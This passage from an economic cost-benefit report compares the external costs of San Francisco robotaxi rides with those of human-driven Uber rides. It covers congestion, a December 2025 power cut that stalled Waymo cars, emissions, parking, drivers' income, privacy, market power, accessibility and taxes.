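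The rush-hour column applies to a car that drives every mile on streets this crowded. A robotaxi that waits for its next request in a quiet neighborhood delays almost nobody, so the analyst should calculate the delay cost of empty miles from traffic on the streets where the car drives them. Both columns also leave out bus passengers. If one vehicle in 50 is a bus with 40 people aboard, the average number of people per vehicle rises from 1.5 to about 2.3, and the cost of delay rises by half.

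### How much Uber and Lyft slowed San Francisco

The best evidence on how such services affect San Francisco's traffic comes from human-driven ride-hailing companies, which California law calls "transportation network companies" (TNCs). SFCTA's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018) found that Uber and Lyft accounted for 51 percent of the increase in hours of delay between 2010 and 2016, 47 percent of the increase in miles driven and 55 percent of the fall in average speed. By 2016 they caused a quarter of all delay in the city and 36 percent of delay downtown, but they had little effect in the western and southern neighborhoods.

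*Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The team, which included researchers from the authority, first collected the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars every five seconds for six weeks in late 2016. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so the team could infer where each trip began and ended.

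They then used the city's travel model to estimate how traffic would have changed without ride-hailing. Engineers had calibrated the model to 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing. So when given the jobs, population and street layout of 2016, it predicted that year's traffic as if Uber and Lyft did not exist.

Finally, they compared the prediction with measured speeds, using the formula above in reverse to convert the travel time on each road segment into the amount of traffic that would cause it. Across about 7,000 combinations of road segment and time of day, that amount had grown 78 percent more than the model predicted. When they added ride-hailing cars and curb stops to the analysis, the unexplained growth disappeared. Each ride-hailing car added 0.69 of a car to the traffic, which suggests that it replaced 0.31 of another.

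Weekday delay rose by 62 percent over the six years, and the researchers estimate that it would have risen by 22 percent without ride-hailing. By these figures, ride-hailing caused 64 percent of the growth in delay, more than the authority's 51 percent. Part of the gap may come from the order of the calculation. Delay rises faster than traffic, so analysts attribute more of it to ride-hailing if they add ride-hailing after the growth in jobs and population instead of before.

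The same data can be used to check the marginal congestion cost. Ride-hailing increased total driving by 5 percent but delay by 33 percent. Each added mile therefore caused 5.6 minutes of delay, of which about 1.1 minutes fell on the added cars. The other 4.5 minutes or so fell on others and are worth about $2.40 per added mile. This is more than the rush-hour figure above, even though it is an average over whole weekdays, partly because it includes delay caused by stopping at the curb.

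The figure is probably lower today because the city has less traffic. According to the authority's 2025 report, traffic is at 92 percent of its 2019 level, and evening speeds on main streets are 15 mph, up from 12 mph in 2017 and 2019. If those streets run at 17 mph when empty, delay per mile has fallen by about two thirds, which would reduce the figure from $2.40 to about 80 cents. But the authority suspects an error in its speed data, which showed an unexplained jump in late 2023, so delay may have fallen less. Testing both $2.40 and 80 cents seems reasonable for weekday trips in busy parts of the city.

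### What the companies said

Uber objected that the study ignored growth in tourism and freight deliveries, and Lyft called it "flawed and an incomplete picture," according to KQED. Tourism is unlikely to explain much of the increase in congestion. The number of visitors grew by 22 percent, but Erhardt and colleagues calculate that this would add at most 1 percent to trips within the city, and many of those added trips would be on foot or by transit. Ride-hailing, by comparison, accounted for 15 percent of vehicle trips.

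The objection about deliveries is stronger. The city's model allows for more trucks as employment grows, but not for the shift to online shopping, and the researchers had no data to test its effect. But deliveries could explain the result only if vans had multiplied on the same streets and at the same hours as Uber and Lyft cars. That could be partly true downtown, but it is less convincing for Valencia Street, a nightlife strip where the authority found that evening congestion had risen sharply.

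Lyft also pointed to research suggesting that ride-hailing reduces congestion. One such study compared American metropolitan areas before and after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues reply that an average for a whole metropolitan area may not reflect what happens downtown, and that Uber's arrival date is a poor measure of how many people use it.

In 2019 the companies paid for the six-city study cited in the previous section, and Uber then accepted that ride-hailing was probably adding to congestion. KTVU's *San Francisco County hardest hit by congestion from ride-hailing* quotes an Uber official saying the effect was "dwarfed by that of private cars and commercial traffic." This is true, but it doesn't affect the marginal cost, because an extra car causes the same delay whether ride-hailing makes up 2 percent of the traffic or 20 percent.

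Lyft replied that ride-hailing is busiest at night and on weekends. The San Francisco data partly support this, since 43 percent of weekday ride-hailing miles were driven between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m. But 26 percent were driven in the morning and evening rush hours, when each mile does the most harm.

### Whether robotaxis have slowed the city

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of robotaxis on San Francisco's traffic. The authority's 2025 report says it is "reasonable to expect" them to add miles and congestion, as ride-hailing did, but that the companies' data are too incomplete and redacted to tell whether they have. Speeds on main streets fell by 4 percent between spring 2024 and spring 2025, and by 6 to 7 percent downtown. People returning to their offices contributed to the slowdown, and robotaxis may have too.

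If Waymo has 1,200 cars in San Francisco and each drives 190 miles a day, they account for about 2.4 percent of the 9.5 million miles that vehicles drive there daily. As a rough estimate, the formula implies about 10 percent more delay if all that driving were additional. If it all replaced Uber rides, and the robotaxis drove 23 percent farther per ride, delay would rise by only about 2 percent. Either increase would be hard to distinguish from a year's ordinary changes in traffic.

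The city has one before-and-after comparison. In August 2025 it let Waymo and a limited number of premium Uber and Lyft cars carry passengers on a part of Market Street closed to private cars. The *Mid-Market Street Loading Evaluation* (2025), from SFMTA, the agency that runs the city's streets and its Muni buses and trams, found that transit trips there took 10.1 minutes in July and 10.0 in October.

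This evidence is weaker than it looks because the travel times are for Muni's weekday peak hours, and at that stage Waymo could not pick up passengers on the street between 6 and 9 a.m. or between 4 and 7 p.m. The comparison may therefore mostly cover hours when the robotaxis weren't there. The agency's next phase, which allows service all day, should be a better test.

For New York, a July 2026 report by Hunter College and Open Plans projects vehicle miles instead of delay. According to Streetsblog NYC, the report estimates that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they replaced no existing taxi trips. They would add roughly another 62,000 if they could park for only 25 percent of their empty time, compared with 58 percent in California. According to the report, robotaxis would more likely replace Uber and Lyft rides gradually, in which case total driving would still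 rise, but by less.

Waymo objected to the assumption that New York's whole taxi fleet could switch to its cars. It had about 3,500 cars nationwide at the time, while New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. That is a fair objection to the more extreme scenarios, but 2,000 cars is well within Waymo's plans for its fleet. If each mile cost other travelers $1 (an invented figure), the 293,800 miles would cost them about $294,000 a day, or $147 per robotaxi. There is also good evidence that reducing traffic helps. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues found in *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that speeds rose by about 10 percent in the part of Manhattan where drivers now pay a charge, and that roads outside it got faster too.

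### Could driverless cars make more room on the road?

In theory, self-driving cars can react faster than human drivers and follow the car ahead more closely, so a lane could carry more cars. But people who can read or sleep in a car may put up with more traffic.

*A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) analyzes both effects. In the model, a fixed number of commuters pass through one bottleneck on the way to work, and all want to arrive at the same time. Each chooses when to leave and whether to drive or take a shared driverless car. A driverless car uses only a fraction κ of the road capacity an ordinary car uses, and its rider minds time in the car only a fraction θ as much as a driver does.

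A low κ shortens the queue for everyone, but a low θ can lengthen it, because riders who mind waiting less will join a longer queue to arrive at a convenient time. If θ is one half, they accept twice as much queuing as drivers do to arrive ten minutes closer to their ideal time. When this lengthens the queue more than the added capacity shortens it, low fares attract too many people to driverless cars. Then, if the city doesn't charge for congestion, a monopolist's high fares can give a lower social cost than fares equal to the cost of one more ride.

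The model probably makes driverless cars look better than they would in San Francisco, because it assumes mature technology that lets cars drive closer together, and it leaves out empty miles. A robotaxi that drives 1.85 miles for each mile with a passenger would use less road space than a private car only if its κ were below 0.54, and less than an Uber that drives 1.5 miles only if its κ were below 0.81. Nobody has shown that today's robotaxis use less road space per mile than other cars. The second effect matters mainly when the rider would otherwise have driven, since an Uber passenger can already read or sleep.

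Driverless cars could also change traffic by choosing different routes. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt. They let human drivers settle into regular routes and then replaced 40 percent of them with driverless cars that learned to minimize their own travel time. Trips by the remaining human drivers became 1.7 percent longer.

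The researchers then penalized each driverless car for the delay it caused. They measured this delay by rerunning the simulation without that car and adding up the change in everyone else's travel time. This is the marginal congestion cost again, calculated for one car instead of from a formula. With the penalty, the human drivers' trips were only 1.1 percent longer than at the start, and the driverless cars' trips also became shorter. But weighting the penalty too heavily slowed traffic as a whole.

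For a 20-minute trip, 1.7 percent is about 20 seconds, worth 18 cents. Robotaxis make up far less than 40 percent of San Francisco's traffic, so for now their routes probably have a much smaller effect than their extra miles. The simulation isolates the effect of route choice, because each driverless car made the same trip at the same time as the human driver it replaced and drove no empty miles.

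### Stopping at the curb and keeping to the speed limit

Most taxi rides involve at least two stops, and on a busy street these can cause more delay than the driving. Erhardt and colleagues estimated that each pickup or drop-off disrupted the curb lane for 145 seconds on major streets and 79 seconds on smaller ones. Passengers need only about a minute to get in or out, but a queue takes time to clear after the car leaves. (Some later work, including Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Curbside Congestion Effects of Ride-hailing Services for Morning Commute*, treats the difference as growth in the length of stops since 2010, which is a misreading.)

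If a lane can carry 800 cars an hour, blocking it for 145 seconds uses as much capacity as 32 passing cars. At the rush-hour cost of $2.13 a mile, one such stop on a 0.3-mile road segment causes about $20 of delay, compared with about 25 cents at midnight. Deng and colleagues cite findings from elsewhere that one more stop reduced speeds by about 1 percent on part of Boren Avenue in Seattle, and that 100 more stops reduced weekday speeds by 3.7 mph in areas of Manhattan.

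These costs cancel out when a robotaxi replaces an Uber that stops in the same places for the same time. But if the robotaxi's stops disrupt a rush-hour lane for 10 percent longer, each one costs others an extra $2. If it pulls into a loading space where an Uber driver would have double-parked, it could save others most of the $20. No public data seem to compare the two services' stops in San Francisco, but an observer with a stopwatch could collect them at a few busy corners.

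Robotaxis may also delay the cars behind them by driving more slowly than people do. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) reported that speeding was very common among drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix. Suppose a robotaxi drives at 25 mph on a street where others would drive at 30. It takes 24 seconds longer to cover a mile, so three cars stuck behind it for that mile lose 72 seconds in total, worth 64 cents.

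The time drivers lose when a self-driving taxi keeps them from speeding probably should not count in full. Some of them would only have reached the next red light sooner, and speeding makes crashes both more likely and more severe. An analyst who counts the lost time should also count the crashes that slower traffic prevents. This delay matters little at rush hour, when downtown traffic moves slower than 25 mph anyway.

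### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. It said that at about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

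Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to retrieve it. The transportation authority's account of a later hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number counts stops, not cars. Waymo says it has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

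According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city recorded 42 separate reports of incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven were about robotaxis blocking Muni vehicles, and one Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late as a result. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to move a robotaxi so that more crews could get in. Another robotaxi blocked a unit responding to a fire near Grant Avenue, though the first crew had already arrived. A third held up an ambulance, which reached its destination 40 minutes late.

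Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold. Their wages for that time might come to a few hundred dollars. The full cost is higher because dispatchers on hold couldn't answer emergency calls, and the city was receiving about 40 percent more of them than usual.

### How to price a blocked street

The delay from a blocked street depends on how long the blockage lasts and how many vehicles arrive in the meantime. Suppose q cars arrive each minute, a stalled car blocks them all for D minutes, and s cars a minute can leave once the way is clear. The queue grows to q × D cars and then shrinks by s − q cars a minute. Adding up everyone's wait gives

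total delay = q × s × D² / (2(s − q)).

If six cars arrive each minute and twelve can leave each minute once the street reopens, a blockage of D minutes causes 6D² vehicle-minutes of delay. A two-minute blockage causes 24 vehicle-minutes of delay, worth about $13. A 20-minute blockage causes 2,400, worth $1,280. The delay is a hundred times as large because the longer blockage holds up ten times as many cars for about ten times as long. For still longer blockages, the formula overstates the delay because drivers turn around or take another street.

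The table applies this to the power cut. It assumes that all 1,593 stops fully blocked a street like this one, that 64 of them (4 percent) each lasted the time shown in the first column, and that the other 1,529 each lasted exactly two minutes.

| Length of the 64 longest stops | Delay from those stops | Delay from the other stops | Cost of all delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 640 hours | 612 hours | $40,000 |
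| 20 minutes | 2,560 hours | 612 hours | $101,000 |
| 40 minutes | 10,240 hours | 612 hours | $347,000 |

A few long stops can therefore account for most of the cost, and the total depends heavily on how long the stops lasted, which Waymo has not made public. But even $347,000 is only about two cents a ride across the roughly 16 million rides Waymo gives in California each year. If such events happen once or twice a year, the ordinary delay they cause has little effect on the comparison with an Uber. They may become more common as fleets grow. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that robotaxis were also involved in traffic jams on July 4, 2026, and that the mayor later backed a bill in Congress to control how the cars behave around first responders.

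Buses need a separate calculation because they carry many people. If the Muni vehicle that lost 41 minutes had 30 passengers, together they lost 20.5 hours, worth about $430. People waiting at stops farther along the line also lost time, and the Department of Transportation values an hour of waiting about twice as highly as an hour of riding.

For a blocked ambulance or fire engine, the main cost is the added risk of death or injury. A 40-minute delay might not harm someone with a broken wrist but might kill someone whose heart has stopped. The city's filing does not include what happened to the patient. If the delay raised the risk of death by one percentage point, its expected cost was 0.01 × $14.2 million, or $142,000, more than the combined cost of the ordinary delay in the first two rows of the table. Ten such delays a year would add about nine cents to the cost of each California ride.

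In each calculation, the analyst should subtract the delay human-driven cars would have caused. Human drivers also block intersections when the lights fail, and some of the 1,593 stops may have been in traffic jams that the power cut would have caused anyway. However, a firefighter can usually get a human driver to move by shouting, and human drivers don't all have to wait for the same remote staff.

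An accurate estimate would need the start time, end time and location of each stop, whether the car was in a traffic lane, and how many vehicles were passing at the time. Waymo reports its stops to the state but claims that the details are confidential. It released the three totals for December 20 as an exception. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA.

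The city's records don't supply the missing details. Its 42 reports amount to less than 3 percent of the number of stops in Waymo's log, and SFMTA says its staff reported more blocked transit vehicles verbally than they had time to write down. Waymo's log, on the other hand, includes stops that obstructed nobody. Without the details, outsiders also can't tell how often robotaxis block streets on ordinary days. By the formula above, a car that blocks a rush-hour lane for five minutes costs others $80, so if that happened on one ride in 200, it would add an average of 40 cents per ride.

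## Pollution, road wear, parking and effects that are hard to price

Apart from crashes and delay, most of a taxi ride's effects on other people are worth a few cents a mile or less. The few that could be larger have no agreed price.

### Greenhouse gases

The climate cost of a ride is the weight of carbon dioxide it releases multiplied by the damage each ton does. The weight is fairly easy to estimate, but governments disagree about the damage. In late 2024 USDOT valued a metric ton released in 2026 at $250. It withdrew its carbon dioxide values in May 2025, citing an executive order on energy. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, lists the state's value as $48 per short ton, or $53 per metric ton, beside a federal value of zero. An executive order is not evidence that carbon dioxide is harmless, so an analyst should still calculate the climate cost at both $53 and $250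 per metric ton.

For the four-mile ride discussed earlier, the robotaxi drives 7.4 miles and the Uber drives six. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases 8.89 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a gasoline Uber that gets 25.5 miles per gallon releases 2.09 kilograms. Electric cars use about 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometers, or roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile. If the power plant releases 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (an assumption for California), an electric Uber's ride releases 0.36 kilograms.

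A robotaxi also has to power its computers. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (2026) cites an estimate of 800 to 1,000 watts for robotaxi-level computing, compared with 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The computers use energy for as long as they run, so slow traffic and waiting increase the energy used per mile. If they draw 900 watts for 20 hours a day and the car drives 190 miles a day, computing uses about 0.1 kilowatt-hours a mile. That brings the total to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, and the robotaxi's ride releases 0.59 kilograms.

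Other estimates of this overhead vary widely. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) says that sensors, computing, communication, mapping and data storage can account for up to 18 percent of total energy use. Motor Transport reports a study of prototype robotaxis in which about 57 percent of the energy went to moving the car. At that share, the robotaxi would use 0.53 kilowatt-hours a mile. But the study included the energy used to store video and retrain the software. A company does both for its whole fleet, and one more ride hardly changes the energy they use.

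The overhead matters more for the world's electricity use than for the cost of a ride. Researchers at MIT calculated that the computers in a billion self-driving cars, each using 840 watts for an hour a day, would cause about as much greenhouse gas as all data centers did at the time, according to the MIT Climate Portal. On a four-mile ride, the computers' share of the carbon dioxide costs less than four cents, even at $250 a ton.

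### Exhaust, particles, noise and road wear

*FHWA's Best Practices for Resilience Investment BCA*, a Federal Highway Administration guide, lists federal values of 1.3 cents per urban car mile for exhaust pollutants other than greenhouse gases and 0.21 cents for noise. These are national averages. The harm from exhaust is probably greater in San Francisco, where more people breathe the exhaust from each mile. A household beside a busy depot may also suffer much more from noise than the average suggests.

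Electric cars have no exhaust, but their tires and brakes still shed particles. In the Caltrans comparison, the federal value for the harm from fine particles (PM2.5, those less than 2.5 micrometers across) is $971,333 per short ton, or about $1.07 a gram. If a car sheds five milligrams a mile, which is a guess, the harm is about half a cent a mile. Electric cars are usually heavier, which wears tires faster, but they brake partly with their motors, which reduces brake wear. Many emissions estimates cover PM10, which includes coarser particles, so an analyst has to check that an estimate covers only fine particles. Applying the fine-particle value to PM10 would greatly overstate the harm.

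Larger tire fragments become microplastics, which have no standard price and are hard to quantify. Smith and Wansley cite estimates that tires produce between 24 and 94 percent of microplastics, depending on the country.

USDOT's table of external costs per mile has no column for road wear. By a common engineering rule, pavement damage rises with the fourth power of the weight on each axle, so a robotaxi 20 percent heavier than an Uber does about twice the damage per mile. But a truck with eight times as much weight on each axle as a car does about 4,000 times the damage, so cars cause very little of the total. This report's table uses a guess of 0.1 cents a mile for all three cars. It prices carbon dioxide at $250 a ton and includes carbon dioxide from power plants, but leaves out their other pollution and all pollution from refineries and car factories.

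| Cents per four-mile ride | Electric robotaxi | Gasoline Uber | Electric Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 14.8 | 52.3 | 9.0 |
| Exhaust pollutants | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Tire and brake particles | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noise | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Road wear | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 21.1 | 65.2 | 14.1 |
| Total with carbon dioxide at $53 a ton | 9.4 | 24.0 | 7.0 |

An extra kilowatt-hour used at night might release twice as much carbon dioxide as assumed here, because solar panels produce nothing then. That would raise the robotaxi's total to about 36 cents and the electric Uber's to 23.

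### Why electric drive is a separate question

The robotaxi does 44 cents less harm than the gasoline Uber because it is electric. Replacing the gasoline Uber with an electric one reduces the harm by 51 cents. Replacing the electric Uber with a robotaxi then adds seven cents, because the robotaxi drives farther and runs its computers. A study that compares a Waymo with a gasoline Uber and attributes the whole difference to self-driving therefore mistakes a benefit of electrification for a benefit of automation.

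Cities can get the benefit of electric driving without robotaxis if human-driven ride-hailing cars go electric. According to the clean-energy organization RMI, a ride-hailing car drives roughly 40,000 miles a year, so electrifying it saves three times as much carbon dioxide as electrifying the average private car. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that electrifying would cost ride-hailing companies less than four cents a mile (UCS). The table implies a benefit from electric driving of 8.5 cents a mile if carbon dioxide is priced at $250 a ton, but only 2.8 cents at $53.

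The California Code of Regulations already requires 30 percent of ride-hailing miles to be electric in 2026, 50 percent in 2027 and 90 percent from 2030. The share was below 1 percent in 2018, according to CalMatters. If the companies exactly meet this year's target, the average four-mile Uber ride does about 50 cents of this kind of harm, and the same ride in a robotaxi does 29 cents less. The robotaxi's advantage disappears once about 86 percent of Uber's miles are electric, which the targets would require by 2030.

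The state also limits each ride-hailing company's average greenhouse gas emissions, which can shrink the saving further. The California Air Resources Board set the 2026 limit at 161 grams per passenger mile. The rule assumes 1.5 passengers for an unshared ride, so a fleet that just meets the limit emits 0.97 kilograms on a four-mile ride, valued at 24 cents. If Waymo takes over one of Uber's gasoline rides, Uber's average improves, and Uber can put off replacing another gasoline car. An analyst who thinks the limit is forcing Uber to change its fleet should therefore compare the robotaxi's 15 cents of carbon dioxide with 24 cents, not 52. State regulators are considering how to include autonomous vehicles in the program (CPUC 2026).

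Someone choosing a ride tonight can reasonably count the whole difference between the two cars. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis for ten years should compare them mainly with electric Ubers. Robotaxi companies might argue that fleet owners switch to electric cars sooner than individual drivers do. That would be a benefit of fleet ownership, and it would count only to the extent that the fleet switches sooner than state law would have required.

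### Parking

Smith and Wansley hope robotaxis will reduce the demand for parking, so that cities can use the land for homes, parks, sidewalks and bicycle lanes. When a car owner takes a robotaxi downtown, a parking space there stays free for a few hours, but the owner's car still takes up a space at home. A city can permanently convert much of its parking only if people own fewer cars.

When someone gives up a car because of robotaxis, the parking space this frees can be worth a lot per ride. Suppose a parking space in San Francisco is worth $300 a month, and someone sells a car and takes 300 robotaxi rides a year instead. The freed space is worth $3,600 a year, or $12 a ride. If only 2 percent of rides are taken by people who gave up a car because of robotaxis, the average over all rides is 24 cents.

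Much of that saving may already be counted in the comparison, because an owner who rents a garage pays for the space as part of the private cost of owning the car. Only free or underpriced parking adds an external saving. USDOT allows land that a city frees to be counted as a one-time benefit equal to its sale value, based on sales of similar land nearby. Adding the yearly rent to the sale price would count the land twice.

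Robotaxis also use land. *Axios' What's next in robotaxis* (2026) reports that Lyft's fleet subsidiary is building an 80,000-square-foot depot for Waymo's cars in Nashville, and that Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots in three cities. If each car needs 400 square feet, including chargers and lanes, the Nashville depot holds 200 cars. A private parking space with its share of the access lane takes about 330 square feet, so each robotaxi has to replace at least 1.2 private cars before it frees any land. The robotaxi's private cost already includes the depot's rent.

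At the curb, robotaxis and Ubers seem to use about the same amount of space, since both park for roughly ten minutes between rides.

Past experience gives little reason to expect car ownership to fall much. Ward found that urban vehicle registrations rose slightly after Uber and Lyft arrived, although some of Henao's passengers reported owning fewer cars. Truslow and Higgins doubt that robotaxis will fully displace private cars for some time. They compare robotaxis to shared bicycles, which many people use while keeping their own. An analyst could test their argument, which fits the registration data, by tracking vehicles per household in neighborhoods with and without robotaxi service, starting several years before the service arrived. Until ownership falls, the calculation should not count freed land as a benefit of robotaxis.

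### Drivers' lost income

Most of the income that drivers lose to robotaxis is a transfer to riders and the companies' owners. The costs to society are the time drivers spend without useful work and the skills they can no longer use, such as knowing where to find passengers.

A rough calculation shows how to include the losses of drivers who are put out of work. Suppose a full-time driver spends eight weeks looking for a job that pays $18 an hour and values the free time at $6 an hour. The driver loses $12 an hour for 320 hours, or $3,840. The driver would have given about 4,000 rides a year, at half an hour of work per ride. The loss is 19 cents a ride when spread over five years of those rides. It would be several times higher for older drivers who never find comparable work.

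The evidence on drivers' earnings is mixed, and most of it comes from Gridwise. Its earlier data showed hourly pay falling by 3.8 to 6.9 percent in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix while rising by 1.0 percent in markets without robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy, a site for drivers. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported in January that gross hourly pay was declining in three of the five robotaxi cities it studied. But *Gridwise's Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16 percent over the two years to the second quarter of 2026.

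These results can all be true. Average quarterly earnings rise if drivers work longer hours or if the lowest earners quit. Two years of inflation would also account for part of the 16 percent. Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

Some drivers in Austin reported larger losses, with earnings down 30 to 40 percent since Waymo arrived, according to *The Rideshare Guy's New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Drivers with the worst losses are the most likely to speak up, but Gridwise's averages can hide such losses. However, UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that, under some policies for assigning rides, adding self-driving cars to a ride-hailing fleet could leave drivers no worse off, or even better off.

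A better study would use tax records to follow the same drivers over time, including those who quit, and compare them with drivers in similar cities without robotaxis. It should also record hours and expenses.

New jobs in robotaxi depots don't offset these losses in the calculation. USDOT doesn't accept job creation as an additional benefit of a project, because it belongs in a different kind of analysis. The depot technicians' wages are already a cost of the ride. The calculation also treats a dollar that a driver loses as equal to one that an Alphabet shareholder gains. Many people would reject that, and USDOT encourages analysts to report separately how different groups fare, although it doesn't recommend weights for each group's gains and losses.

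### Transit revenue and walking

Muni's lost fares are likewise a transfer, but any service cuts that follow are a real cost. If Muni runs a bus every 12 minutes instead of every 10, the average wait rises by one minute. USDOT values an hour of waiting at $38.80, so 1,000 daily passengers would together lose about $650 a day. The analyst should subtract what Muni saves on drivers and buses.

Critics fear that robotaxis will undermine transit. Smith and Wansley think they could replace little-used suburban and rural routes at a lower cost, which would let agencies concentrate on busy lines. Both could happen in the same city. An analyst could measure the effect on transit by comparing changes in ridership and service hours on routes where robotaxis are common with changes on similar routes elsewhere, then valuing the time passengers lose.

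A robotaxi ride that replaces a walk also means the rider gets less exercise. In late 2024 USDOT valued the reduced risk of death from an additional walking trip (0.86 miles on average) at $8.06 for adults aged 20 to 74. That is far more than the cost of all the pollution in the table. But the rider bears most of this loss, so it belongs on the separate line for riders, along with whatever they gain from not walking.

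### Surveillance by the cars' cameras

People on the sidewalk have not agreed to be filmed, so any loss of privacy is an external cost. Smith and Wansley worry most about companies using or sharing the recordings for purposes other than driving. The recordings may also help the police solve a crime or show who caused a crash, which benefits people outside the car.

An analyst could measure the cost of being filmed by asking residents what they would pay for a rule that made companies delete recordings within a day. If 800,000 San Franciscans would pay an average of $5 a year, the cost is $4 million a year. At 20 rides a day each, 1,200 cars would give about 8.8 million rides a year, so the cost is about 46 cents a ride. People often demand much more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so asking how much they would accept to be filmed could produce a much higher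 figure. The analyst should also subtract the cost of recordings by Uber drivers' dashboard cameras.

One more robotaxi ride probably reduces privacy by almost nothing, because a few hundred robotaxis already film the busy streets many times a day. Privacy therefore matters when a city decides whether to admit a fleet or what the fleet may do with its recordings, but hardly at all when someone chooses a ride.

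### Market power

When a company with few rivals raises its fares, most of the extra money is a transfer from riders to its owners. The loss to society comes from the rides people no longer take. Suppose rides cost $16 to provide and a monopolist raises the fare from $16 to $20, and the number of rides falls from 100 to 80. The remaining riders pay $320 more, which is a transfer. The 20 lost rides were worth between $16 and $20 each to riders, or about $2 more than cost on average, so the loss is $40. If each of those rides would also have done $2 of uncompensated harm, the avoided harm offsets the loss and society is no worse off overall.

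Smith and Wansley expect a concentrated market, because large fleets have lower costs and attract more riders. They think the danger is greatest if robotaxis put the alternatives out of business. But Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes a study that found ride-hailing platforms still more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators. Truslow and Higgins favor networks that offer both self-driving and human-driven cars, because riders could then choose between them. Lyft, which helped fund their paper, would benefit, though riders might too.

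So far, Waymo seems to have increased competition in San Francisco. It has a larger share of ride bookings there than Lyft, according to YipitData figures cited by Underscore SF. Gridwise found that the platforms' median fee per human-driven ride in the city fell from $3.10 to $1.64 in two years, while the median price to riders stayed at $16.95. Nationwide, the median fee rose by 19 percent over the same period. This pattern is consistent with Uber and Lyft competing harder for drivers, but it doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause.

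The best evidence of market power would be how fares change when a competitor enters or leaves a city. An analyst could compare that change with fare changes in similar cities, then estimate how many rides people gave up because of higher fares.

### Access for disabled people

New mobility for people who can't drive is a benefit, but most of it goes to the riders, so it belongs with their costs and benefits rather than with the effects on others. Only the improvement over the baseline counts, and many people who can't drive already use Uber.

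For example, a blind rider might pay the same fare for either car but value a robotaxi trip at $5 more, because there is no driver to turn away a guide dog. If the rider takes 20 trips a month either way, the gain on those trips is $100. If the rider also takes 10 new trips, USDOT's usual method values each at half as much, or $2.50, because the rider did not think those trips worthwhile before. The total benefit is $125 a month.

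A robotaxi may be worse than an Uber for someone who needs help getting into the car. Kaplan notes in the GW Engineering article that it is easy to forget what drivers provide besides driving. Smith and Wansley add that disabled people could lose out if private robotaxis replaced transit, which must meet stricter accessibility requirements. The average benefit across all disabled riders could therefore be positive even if wheelchair users are worse off.

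To measure these effects, researchers could recruit people with different disabilities to request the same trips from both services. They would record how long each person waited, whether a suitable car came, and whether the person reached the door of the destination. They could then survey the participants about how much those differences are worth to them.

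## Taxes and charges already paid

San Francisco already taxes robotaxi and Uber rides, and drivers of gasoline cars also pay fuel tax. An analyst has to subtract those taxes from private cost before adding the harm to other people, and can then see how much of the harm they would cover.

### Why the tax comes out and the harm goes in

Suppose a robotaxi ride uses $15 worth of car, labor and electricity and delays other drivers by $2 worth of time. The social cost is $17. If the city charges the company $2 a ride for the delay, the company's private cost is also $17, but the social cost doesn't change because the charge is a transfer from the company to the city. Adding the $2 of delay to the private cost would give $19 and count the delay twice.

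This mistake can reverse the answer when only one service pays the charge. If an Uber ride uses $15.50 of resources, causes $2.50 of harm and pays no charge, its social cost is $18, and the robotaxi is $1 cheaper. If the robotaxi's charge is left in, the robotaxi looks $1 more expensive.

The opposite mistake is to leave out the harm because the tax has "paid for" it. This gives the right total here only because the tax happens to equal the harm. If the tax were 64 cents, the analyst would get $15.64 and miss $1.36 of delay.

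Some taxes should stay in the cost estimate. A depot technician who earns $30 an hour before income tax could probably do $30 worth of work an hour for another employer, so the whole wage is a cost. The taxes to subtract are those on the ride, the fuel and the use of the car. Airport fees and bridge tolls can be part cost and part transfer. If an airport charges $5 a pickup and spends $1 of it on staff and curb space that the pickup requires, the $1 is a cost and the other $4 is a transfer.

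### What a San Francisco ride pays

The largest charge is San Francisco's tax on fares for ride-hailing and robotaxi rides that start in the city. According to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*, the rate is 3.25 percent, or 1.5 percent if the passenger asks to share the ride, even if nobody else gets in. If the ride leaves the city, the tax applies only to the part of the fare for the distance inside it.

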